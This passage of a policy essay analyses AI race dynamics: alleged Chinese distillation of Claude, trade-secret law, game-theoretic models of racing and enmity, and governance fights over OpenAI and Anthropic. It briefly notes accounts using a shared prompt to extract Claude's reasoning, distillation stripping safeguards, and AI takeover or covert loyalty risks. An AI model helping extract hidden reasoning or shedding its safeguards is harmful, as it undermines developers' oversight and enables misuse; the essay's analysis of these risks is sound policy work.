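The allegations in September were much larger. Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July, according to Exame's Brazilian report *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). It accused seven Chinese developers in all, and said every campaign had targeted models on general release and none had targeted Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

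| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | More than 12 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | More than 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named again |
| Alibaba | Not named | More than 151 million from May to July |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company competes with the developers it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused six named Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. The evidence of large-scale copying is therefore fairly good.

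The copiers' gains are less clear. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Some of the September exchanges may therefore have served customers as well as, or instead of, training new models.

CNAS argues that the February totals were large enough to matter. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for one important stage in training its R1 model. CNAS claims that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger than that, but an equal three-way split would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's actual share was under 1 percent of the exchanges, which would be less than 4 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length.

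### Washington's response and China's objections

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. The office promised to share information with the companies and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. It also acknowledged that legitimate distillation is vital to making small, open models.

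The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorized copying, and would allow it to impose sanctions. The bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate.

The memorandum conceded that copies do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, citing the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If he is right, copying could spread some dangerous abilities with little loss.

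Chinese critics see a double standard. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built well-known models using the outputs of OpenAI's models. It also notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The paper's other examples include the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That example is weaker because Moonshot had released the model openly, so nobody needed false accounts to use it.

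The Fudan article also credits Chinese developers with real innovations, including DeepSeek's methods for making models cheaper to run, and accuses Washington of using security to exclude competitors. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven developers. The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it does not settle whether the copying makes AI more dangerous.

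### Why trade-secret law probably does not cover distillation

American politicians often call distillation theft. In the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that none of the usual kinds of intellectual property fits distillation well. Copyright protects a model's software, which a distiller never sees, but not text without a human author. Patents cover particular inventions, and a distiller can learn from a model's answers without using a patented method.

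Trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. An AI company sells its model's answers to anyone with an account, so it can hardly claim that those answers are secret. The companies' best argument is that someone with thousands of fake accounts learns more than any ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an American appeals court allowed a similar claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. Sokhansanj thinks a distillation claim is very unlikely to succeed under current law.

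New facts could change this. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full private reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. In September, according to Exame, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba's accounts had all used the same prompt to extract Claude's chain of reasoning. Toner also leaves open the possibility that recreating a competitor's training data counts as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

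The false accounts may be a better target for a lawsuit. Using false identities to get back in after a company has closed an account might be a crime under the American computer-fraud law, though breaking a website's terms usually is not. Even if the case were strong, a judgment would be hard to enforce against people in China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* therefore recommends sanctions. The American government would start by restricting exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training. If the campaigns continued, it would block almost all dealings with the three companies.

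The law is much clearer about outright theft. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, became the first person convicted of economic espionage involving AI, after taking confidential files largely about Google's AI chips. In 2023 an intruder obtained information about OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model at once or train it further, without needing to distil it.

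Theft of a model's weights is a greater worry for catastrophic risk than distillation. Distillation can copy only the models that a company offers to users, and it copies them imperfectly. A thief could take a model that its developer had withheld because it was too dangerous to release, as Anthropic withheld Mythos.

### How much of the lead copying recovers

The earlier estimate that copying wins back about 6.5 months of a 13-month American lead comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), and ChinaTalk considers it the best available. IFP uses the past relationship between computing power and capability to convert America's 16 to 1 advantage in computing power into a 13-month lead. It then calibrates the effect of distillation using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments training smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model.

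Those experiments are weak evidence about the race at the frontier. They show that a small model can learn a lot from a much larger one made by the same company. A Chinese developer copying Claude already has a strong model and can see only what Anthropic shows its customers. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence scarce and reports that other estimates are similar on average but vary widely.

We can check the estimate against the observed gap. If computing power alone would put China 13 months behind, but the actual gap is seven months, then everything that helps China catch up must narrow the gap by about six months. ChinaTalk, however, puts the actual gap at about nine months, which would reduce that figure to about four. The table also includes a ratio of 10 to 1, a low estimate of the American advantage in computing power, with each doubling again worth 3.25 months.

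| Advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Actual gap | Months left for all forms of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 months | 7 months | 3.8 months |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 months | 9 months | 1.8 months |

Even the largest figure in the last column is slightly below IFP's estimate of 6.5 months for distillation alone. That estimate could still be right if another disadvantage, such as having fewer experienced researchers, would have left China further behind than its shortage of computing power alone would.

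Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind. She gives at least as much weight to other causes, including their own innovations and other ways of obtaining American secrets. Epoch AI says ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, gossip or work out a rival's method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, without having to copy its outputs through false accounts.

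Sokhansanj doubts that distillation is important because DeepSeek has some of China's best models yet made few of the exchanges in February. The September allegations weaken his argument, since Anthropic attributes 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks, 80 times its February total.

The value of copying a model also changes over time. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that Claude's outputs became much more useful for training other models once Claude was unusually good at carrying out long tasks with software tools. He expected that advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

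A proper experiment would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS calculates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the data. The companies' new defences may provide a rougher test. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is worth six months of progress, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. But the American rule on overseas data centres took effect in the same period, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any widening of the gap.

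### What stopping the copying would achieve

If IFP's estimate is right and the copying stopped completely, the American lead would double from 6.5 to 13 months. IFP recommends action against distillation as one of several ways to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the automation of AI research. Anthropic says a large lead would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. The reason is not obvious, since a country that is far behind may be more willing to accept limits on the leader but may also see safety talks as a way to keep it behind.

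Even a doubled lead would bring caution only if the leader chose to use the extra time for it, and there is little sign that Washington would, as discussed in the previous section. A longer lead also wouldn't widen the much smaller gaps between American companies, which limit how long any one of them can pause.

Stopping the copying could make the American companies race harder. According to Just Security, copying undermines their business because they spend billions on training and need to sell something that nobody else has. But if rivals soon copy whatever the winner makes, there is also less to gain from arriving first. In Gan's model, halving how much the contest depends on arrival dates lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent. These figures describe competition among three labs, however, and foreign copying might make winning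 less valuable without changing how much speed helps a lab win.

Copied models may be dangerous because they lack safeguards, whatever the size of the lead. Just Security cites research suggesting that adversarial distillation can weaken a model's restrictions on harmful use. If a Chinese developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model's abilities, including terrorists. Preventing such copying could lower the risk of misuse even if the United States never slowed down. Sokhansanj wants the government to test whether distillation passes on dangerous abilities and removes safeguards, and whether models that anyone can already download provide the same help.

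### When enforcement raises enmity

In the Armstrong model with public information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Only the follower's enmity matters here, because a follower that hates losing will give up more safety to get in front. Sanctions could both lengthen the lead and make the follower more hostile.

Nobody has measured these quantities, but suppose for illustration that the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. The leader's safety level is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster.

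| What happens | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying continues | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The lead doubles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The lead and enmity both double | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| The lead doubles and enmity rises to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The lead and enmity both rise by half | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Enforcement fails and enmity rises by half | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Doubling the lead alone gives full safety, but if enmity doubles too, safety does not change. An enmity of 1.2 exceeds the model's usual limit of 1 and means that the follower would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Smaller changes can cancel out in the same way. Enforcement improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity, so enforcement that angers the follower without slowing it is worse than doing nothing.

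Some evidence suggests that enforcement would increase hostility. Just Security says China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The State Department has told American diplomats worldwide to raise the copying with foreign governments, and the Fudan article treats the whole campaign as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But the accusations, at least, did not stop the two governments from talking. American security agencies named the six Chinese companies on 8 September, and Washington announced its new AI dialogue with Beijing 17 days later.

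Heavier sanctions might interfere with that cooperation directly. If American engineers needed a licence to share technical information with DeepSeek, they might also avoid discussing safety tests with it. Just Security proposes an exemption for conversations about AI safety and risk. Even with an exemption, Chinese researchers might not want to take part.

Some measures should lengthen the lead while being much less provocative than sanctions. A company that checks its customers' identities or guards its model weights better is protecting its own property without punishing anyone. Sokhansanj and Toner both recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do so through the Frontier Model Forum, so the dispute has led three competitors to cooperate. If these defences work as well as they appear to in Anthropic's early figures, sanctions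 would add little to the lead and could still increase hostility.

### Secrecy and safety information

Protecting AI systems against copying also limits what outsiders can learn about them. When a company hides a system's reasoning to prevent distillation, it also hides that reasoning from independent researchers, who might have checked it for signs of deception. A company that fears copying may also wait longer to release its best systems. This keeps Chinese developers from training on those systems' outputs, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to slow down.

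Toner told the Senate that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risk. She wants them to disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train their models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient and how far AI has automated their research. She also wants legal protection for employees who report dangers. Little of that information overlaps with the trade secrets that rivals want, such as model weights, training methods, data and chip designs.

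Progress in automating research is the difficult item on Toner's list, because disclosing it could show a rival which approach is working. She suggests that companies could show sensitive material to the government or to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. That protects the secret but does less to reassure a rival, who has to trust the auditor's judgment. A Chinese company would have particular reason to doubt an American auditor.

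### Would full openness be safer?

Companies could avoid the problems of partial secrecy by publishing everything they learn about making AI more capable. Gan finds that this would slow the race as much as a common rule would. In his model, when three labs publish every finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so each has a one-in-three chance of the prize however fast it works.

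Openness also removes the hazard externality in his model. A lab working separately bears only a third of the labs' losses from its speed but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. When the three labs share a frontier, one lab's extra research moves each of them forward by a third as much as it would have moved that lab alone. The lab then gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the loss, so it has the same reason to hold back as the group does.

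Gan warns that real publication falls short of this ideal. Labs publish after a delay, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. A delay alone brings back part of the contest. By his formula, a lab six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 44 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of 33 percent.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that openness about source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time that advanced AI arrives. A leader with a close rival might then lose the race if it used any safety method that caused a delay or reduced performance. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

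The two arguments differ over whether a developer can still win the race after research is published. Gan assumes that nobody can gain an advantage by adding a private discovery to the shared ones, so no one is ahead for the others to overtake. In Bostrom's account, the developers are close together but one of them can still finish first, perhaps through a last step that it keeps to itself. Publishing most findings could therefore be more dangerous than publishing none, because it removes the leader's advantage while still allowing one developer to win. This fits the role-play games, in which companies usually kept racing even when all research was public.

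Gan and Bostrom also differ over how openness affects speed. In Gan's model, the shared frontier advances according to the average of the labs' research, so three labs that each devote half their computing power to research advance it no faster than one such lab would. Real researchers who read one another's results avoid repeating experiments and build on each other's ideas, which is why Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI development. A faster shared frontier would leave less time for safety research unless the labs cut their own efforts as sharply as Gan predicts.

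The third difference is that Gan models labs within a single country. He notes that if those labs published only to one another, they would also have to limit foreign access. American companies that adopted his version of openness among themselves would therefore still have to solve the problem of Chinese copying, unless Chinese developers joined them and published everything too. Many Chinese companies already release their models' weights, but a released model does not reveal what its developer has learned since.

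Copying through distillation is a kind of involuntary openness, though it takes months and exposes only released models. It narrows the leader's advantage, as Bostrom feared. But the leading companies keep their private research and still have a prize to race for, so distillation brings little of the restraint that Gan's model predicts.

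## Disputes over who controls AI developers and their systems

Founders, directors, competitors and governments fight over who runs AI developers and what their systems are allowed to do. Some researchers think this struggle could be more dangerous than a victory by any of the contenders, in which case settling it would matter more than winning it.

The claim depends on how much the contenders differ. Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe under developer A and a 14 percent risk under developer B, and a fight for control adds 10 percentage points whoever wins. A's supporters should then let B win, because even certain victory for A would remove only 4 points of risk, less than the fight adds. If B's risk were 40 percent, a fight would lower the overall risk as long as it raised A's chance of winning by more than 33 points. Someone who thinks the contenders are about equally careful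 can therefore accept the claim easily, while anyone who expects one of them to conquer the others, as Aschenbrenner does, has good reason to reject it.

### The steering-wheel comparison

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) compares humanity to passengers who fight over a car's steering wheel and crash before they get anywhere. Young argues that the greatest near-term existential risk may come from the competition to develop AGI rather than from a misaligned AGI. Before anyone builds AGI, rivals might abandon precautions, attack one another or start a war because they believe someone else is ahead.

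The car comparison fits the risk of war better than the risk of losing control of AI. If the car is heading for a cliff, it will go over even after the passengers stop fighting, unless somebody brakes. Similarly, a truce over who controls AI lowers the risk of losing control of it only if the truce also slows development or improves safety work. Young concedes another weakness in the comparison, since the world may split into rival blocs, each with its own car. A bloc that settles its internal disputes could still collide with another.

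### What the theorem assumes

Young supports the argument with a game in which developers interact repeatedly. In each period, a developer chooses whether to cooperate or defect, how much of its computing power to use for AGI research, and whether to share its findings. Its payoff rises with its own capability, the stock of shared knowledge and a collective security system, and falls as its rivals become more capable.

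The main theorem gives three conditions under which all developers can cooperate and share their findings in every period. In the table, *C* is what a developer gains by cooperating, *D* is what it gains by defecting and *P* is the punishment for defecting. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives the next period relative to this one. *B* reflects how much sharing boosts a developer's own capability, and θ is a charge on developers that have not passed an audit.

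| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Shared knowledge is valuable enough | *C* > *P* + *B* |
| Verification is affordable | θ ≤ *C*/δ |
| Punishment is severe enough | *P* ≥ *D*/δ |

Since δ is less than 1, the last condition makes *P* larger than *D*, and the first makes *C* larger than *P*. Cooperation is therefore worth more to a developer than defection even without a threat of punishment, so the theorem's assumptions rule out the prisoner's dilemma that Young wants to solve. For example, if defecting is worth 9 and δ is 0.9, the punishment must be at least 10 and cooperating must be worth more than 10.

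The equations also omit most of what makes cooperation hard, including the choice between cooperating and defecting. In the model, sharing has no downside for a developer, because it raises the developer's own capability and adds to shared knowledge without making any rival more capable. Real companies keep findings secret because rivals could use them. The theorem also does not specify how much computing power goes into AGI research, so every developer could cooperate in Young's sense while going as fast as possible.

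The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a result for games in which everyone sees every defection. But the model assumes that an audit catches only 80 percent of the defectors it examines. If auditors examined one developer in ten each period, they would need 12.5 periods on average to catch a defector. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how much such a delay can matter.

The paper's game includes neither catastrophes nor misaligned AI systems, so its mathematics cannot show that the fight for control is more dangerous than the technology. That claim is one of the paper's premises and needs other evidence, such as the record of arms races and the analysis of preventive war.

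### Hanson on expecting a total war

The economist Robin Hanson described a similar danger 17 years earlier in *Total Tech Wars* (2008), part of a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that people can treat any new technology as a contest and any contest as a total war, and that a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes it does. A group that believes its opponent will accept nothing short of total victory concludes that it must never cooperate, share its technology or tolerate much dissent at home. Its opponent then has good reason to do the same.

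Hanson contrasts this with most conflicts in modern societies, which take place within "systems of peace and property", where winners seldom hurt others much by spending what they have won. He would like the developers of a powerful technology to seek profits and come to depend on one another, as ordinary firms do. He accepts that a group might have to wage total war if it has enough evidence that powerful rivals are doing so. But he warns against treating loose talk about such a war as evidence, and thinks governments tend to overestimate the advantages of being first.

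Yudkowsky replied that the technology itself might let one developer take everything, regardless of what anyone expected. He distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate, even when developers keep their discoveries secret. If it is somewhat steeper, a secretive developer can pull ahead and dominate, but sharing discoveries prevents this. If it includes sudden jumps, a developer that has shared everything so far can make one more discovery and then be able to take over the world. He thought expectations could bring about a total war only in the second case, and that AI belonged in the third.

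This disagreement affects whether any settlement would hold. If progress is moderately steep, rivals can remove the danger of domination by agreeing to share, but if it comes in jumps, the same agreement fails when somebody makes the last discovery. Yudkowsky mentioned binding agreements as a possible answer, with continuous monitoring or inspection of each side's source code. Progress so far has looked more smooth or moderately steep, since Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. But AI systems that improve their successors could produce jumps that haven't been seen yet.

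### Secure ownership of computers

Hanson's peaceful competition works only if winners and losers can keep their property. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, examine that condition for brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would run a copy of a human brain as software. They conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if thieves could easily steal it.

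Stolen processing time would be valuable because an emulation could use it to make more copies of itself. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* records Eckersley's view that a thousand times more resources could bring a thousand times more capacity, because the copies would share a goal and need little management. He also thought that emulations with reason to fear one another might have an incentive to attack first.

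To see why, suppose two rivals each own 100 units of computing power. A successful attacker captures everything the other side has, while an unsuccessful one loses 50 units. If the rival would otherwise remain peaceful, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 33 percent. If the rival will make the same kind of attack unless it is attacked first, the threshold falls to 20 percent because waiting is riskier. Between those two thresholds, each side attacks only because it expects the other to, which is Hanson's self-fulfilling war. If computers were secure enough to keep the chance of success below 20 percent, neither side would have reason to attack, even if it expected the other to.

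Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the case for openness also depends on security. Publishing emulation technology appears to make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but openness may be more dangerous if computers are unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour open research because they see some arguments that security is achievable.

Like hypothetical brain emulations, today's AI systems run on computers that somebody could steal time on, and their weights are easy to copy. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that security is not yet good enough to make openness safe. Better security would help whichever company or country ended up ahead, so rivals can agree on it more easily than on who should lead.

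Property rights also leave a successful owner with enormous power. In a later conversation, Eckersley suggested an agreement resembling a constitution, according to Open Philanthropy's notes (2016). It would set out the rights and duties of everyone involved, including the AI systems, and limit the owners' power when several parties wanted to use the same systems.

### The fight over OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and people have fought over who should control it ever since it became valuable. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not stop the staff from continuing the work elsewhere. Anyone who wins control of a developer to slow it down faces the same difficulty while rivals are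 hiring its staff.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted the court to remove Altman and undo a 2025 restructuring that had turned the company's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The newspaper reports that he sought $150 billion, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts the sum at up to $134 billion.

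In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limits were three years for his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

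The Decoder reports that at trial, OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. If that is true, competition changed who controls the company as well as how fast it works. But the argument also suited OpenAI's legal defense. OpenAI's lawyer in turn accused Musk of suing to sabotage a competitor.

The verdict did not change the number of rivals or require any company to spend more on safety. It may have helped OpenAI go faster. An analyst quoted in The Free Press Journal said the result had removed the worst case for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Money from such a sale could pay for more computing power.

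A victory for Musk might have disrupted OpenAI badly enough to slow it. Gan's model suggests that this would lower the risk, but the model does not account for a slowing lab's resources passing to its competitors. Many of OpenAI's staff and chips would probably have gone to rivals, including Musk's own company.

Despite the lawsuit, Musk and Altman both supported Amodei's call for a slowdown four months after the verdict. In June, a judge had dismissed another suit between their companies, in which xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal its secrets (*US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Neither ruling gave either company a way to check what the other was building.

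### Anthropic and the defence department

A government can also dispute a developer's right to limit what customers do with its systems. Early in 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and OpenAI agreed to supply the department with its models.

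This dispute is about how AI is used, so settling it would do little to change how fast anyone develops it. But an agreement that firmly limited autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could make an accidental war or a seizure of power less likely, even if the race didn't slow down.

A limit that binds only Anthropic would achieve much less than one that binds every supplier. If the department can buy a similar model elsewhere, it can move the contract and go ahead with the use. Competitors who see a company lose business this way also learn that such limits are expensive. A law or a common standard for all suppliers would avoid both problems, but a private settlement between Anthropic and the department might not. Any of these would improve trust between the two, which could help the government learn about dangerous capabilities early.

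### Mergers and a single national project

Combining developers is one way to end a fight between them. How this affects the risk of catastrophe depends on which developers combine and how many remain.

Suppose that three developers have capabilities of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7 in the public-information version of the Armstrong model, with enmity at its maximum of 1. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the two followers merge and reach a capability of 1.1, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the leader merges with the second developer instead, the lead grows to at least 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent or less, but the strongest developer gains even more power.

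Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider the most extreme merger, in which the West has only one AGI project. They expect this to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since teams within the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. A single project would also lose the benefits of competition, such as rivals examining one another's systems and publishing safety research to look more responsible.

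It is unclear how a single American project would affect the race with China. Pooling chips could give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and a larger bureaucracy might slow the American one. If Washington had created the project to beat China, slowing down at the decisive stage could also become politically harder. A single project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

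Davidson and Hadshar worry most about the concentration of power. If a single project had no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly made its AI loyal to a small group. The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so its owners could keep them for themselves. A government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but it could also remove them later. Officials could not so easily remove the checks that separate companies place on one another, because those come from having to compete to survive.

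Davidson and Hadshar conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good. Their view depends partly on how likely they think an AI takeover is. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project would cut the risk of takeover by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project is worth having only if the risk of takeover would otherwise be above 12 percent. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misalignment below 10 percent and doubt that a single project would reduce it much. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might accept a good deal of concentrated power for even a modest reduction.

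Yudkowsky took almost the opposite view of power. In the debate with Hanson, he found a future without any single highest authority "obviously abhorrent", because its inhabitants would waste vast resources on attack and defence. In his view, that authority need not be a dictator and could be a world federation with its own military. A national AI project would be very different from such a federation, since most of the people it affected would have no say in it.

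### Standing aside for a rival

A developer could also promise to stop competing when someone else is close to success. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

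In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This would remove a rival when a close race is most dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether the other project is careful enough and close enough, and a company that has spent years racing can easily persuade itself that nobody else qualifies. Competitors cannot rely on the promise when they plan, so it does little to reduce the pressure to race beforehand.

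A company could also lose by keeping the promise. If it has a 20 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, standing aside gives up an expected 20. Suppose its continued racing would add 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which it would lose 500. Standing aside then avoids an expected loss of 25, so the company gains by keeping its promise. If racing added only 3 points, standing aside would avoid an expected loss of just 15, and the company would do better to keep racing. The promise is therefore most believable from a company that both fears disaster and thinks its own racing makes one more likely.

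If the company helps the leader by handing over its chips and researchers for capability work, the leader goes faster and gains power without becoming more careful. The promise would do more for safety if the help went to testing and alignment research and the leader accepted outside checks in return.

### Sharing the gains

Rivals have less to fight over if the loser also receives part of the prize, which lowers enmity in the Armstrong model. If the winner keeps 60 percent and the loser receives 40, losing is two thirds as good as winning, so enmity is one third. The table shows how the leader's safety level changes with the loser's share when two developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3.

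| Loser's share of the prize | Enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

Small shares help only a little in this example, and most of the improvement comes as the share rises from 30 to 40 percent. A company might agree to give up that much if it thought it was as likely to lose as to win, but a clear leader would have little reason to. The agreement is therefore easier to reach before anyone knows who is ahead.

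Companies already share gains by owning parts of one another. Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, has invested heavily in OpenAI and profits when OpenAI does well. If two competitors each owned a quarter of the other, each would gain a third as much from the other's win as from its own, and enmity over money would fall from 1 to about 0.67. Competition authorities would object, with some justification, because firms that own parts of each other also have less reason to keep prices low or to report each other's failures.

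Sharing profits cannot settle every part of the contest, because governments care about security and some founders care about what AI will become. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could also refuse to pay, and nobody could force it to. Profit-sharing therefore suits companies under a working legal system much better than it suits rival states that each expect the other to escape all control.

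Young proposes a consortium whose members regularly exchange model weights. Full members might need, for example, a fifth of the computing power of the leading labs. They would register each large training run in advance, in a form that hides their secrets but lets others check it later. A member that broke the rules would lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours.

Losing access to a consortium would hurt a member that still needed the others. But a member that left would keep all the model weights it had already received, so the best time to leave would be just before the last step to AGI. This is the case of sudden jumps that Yudkowsky describes. A consortium would also decide who was allowed to work at the frontier, which would give its members joint power over everyone outside it. A single theft could expose the work of all the members.

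### When a settlement lowers the larger risk

A settlement between rivals lowers the risk from racing if it changes how they develop AI, for example by limiting their speed, funding safety work or letting each side check the other. If OpenAI and Musk's company settled by giving the same evaluators access to both, that would be useful even if neither paid the other. A large payment and an apology alone would not change how they race.

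The effect of greater trust also depends on how much trust there is to begin with. In the RAND game, the threshold for holding back is a 60 percent chance that the other side will too. A settlement that raises each side's estimate of that chance from 50 to 65 percent could therefore end the race. An increase from 20 to 35 percent would not change either side's choice by itself, though it may make a later agreement easier to reach.

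Some settlements reduce what rivals know about each other. Musk also sued Apple and OpenAI together, and in September 2026 he asked to drop Apple from the case after settling with it. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused to show OpenAI the terms. A private deal like this ends one dispute but leaves the remaining party uncertain about what the others agreed to. An open trial is slower and more hostile, but it can reveal facts about a developer that outsiders would otherwise never see.

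Unlike a dispute between companies, a dispute between governments can itself become a catastrophe if it leads to war. An agreement over Taiwan would not slow AI training, but it could remove the most likely trigger for a war between the United States and China during an AI race. The steering-wheel comparison therefore fits disputes between governments much better than a lawsuit between two companies, where the loser can appeal and both can continue developing models.
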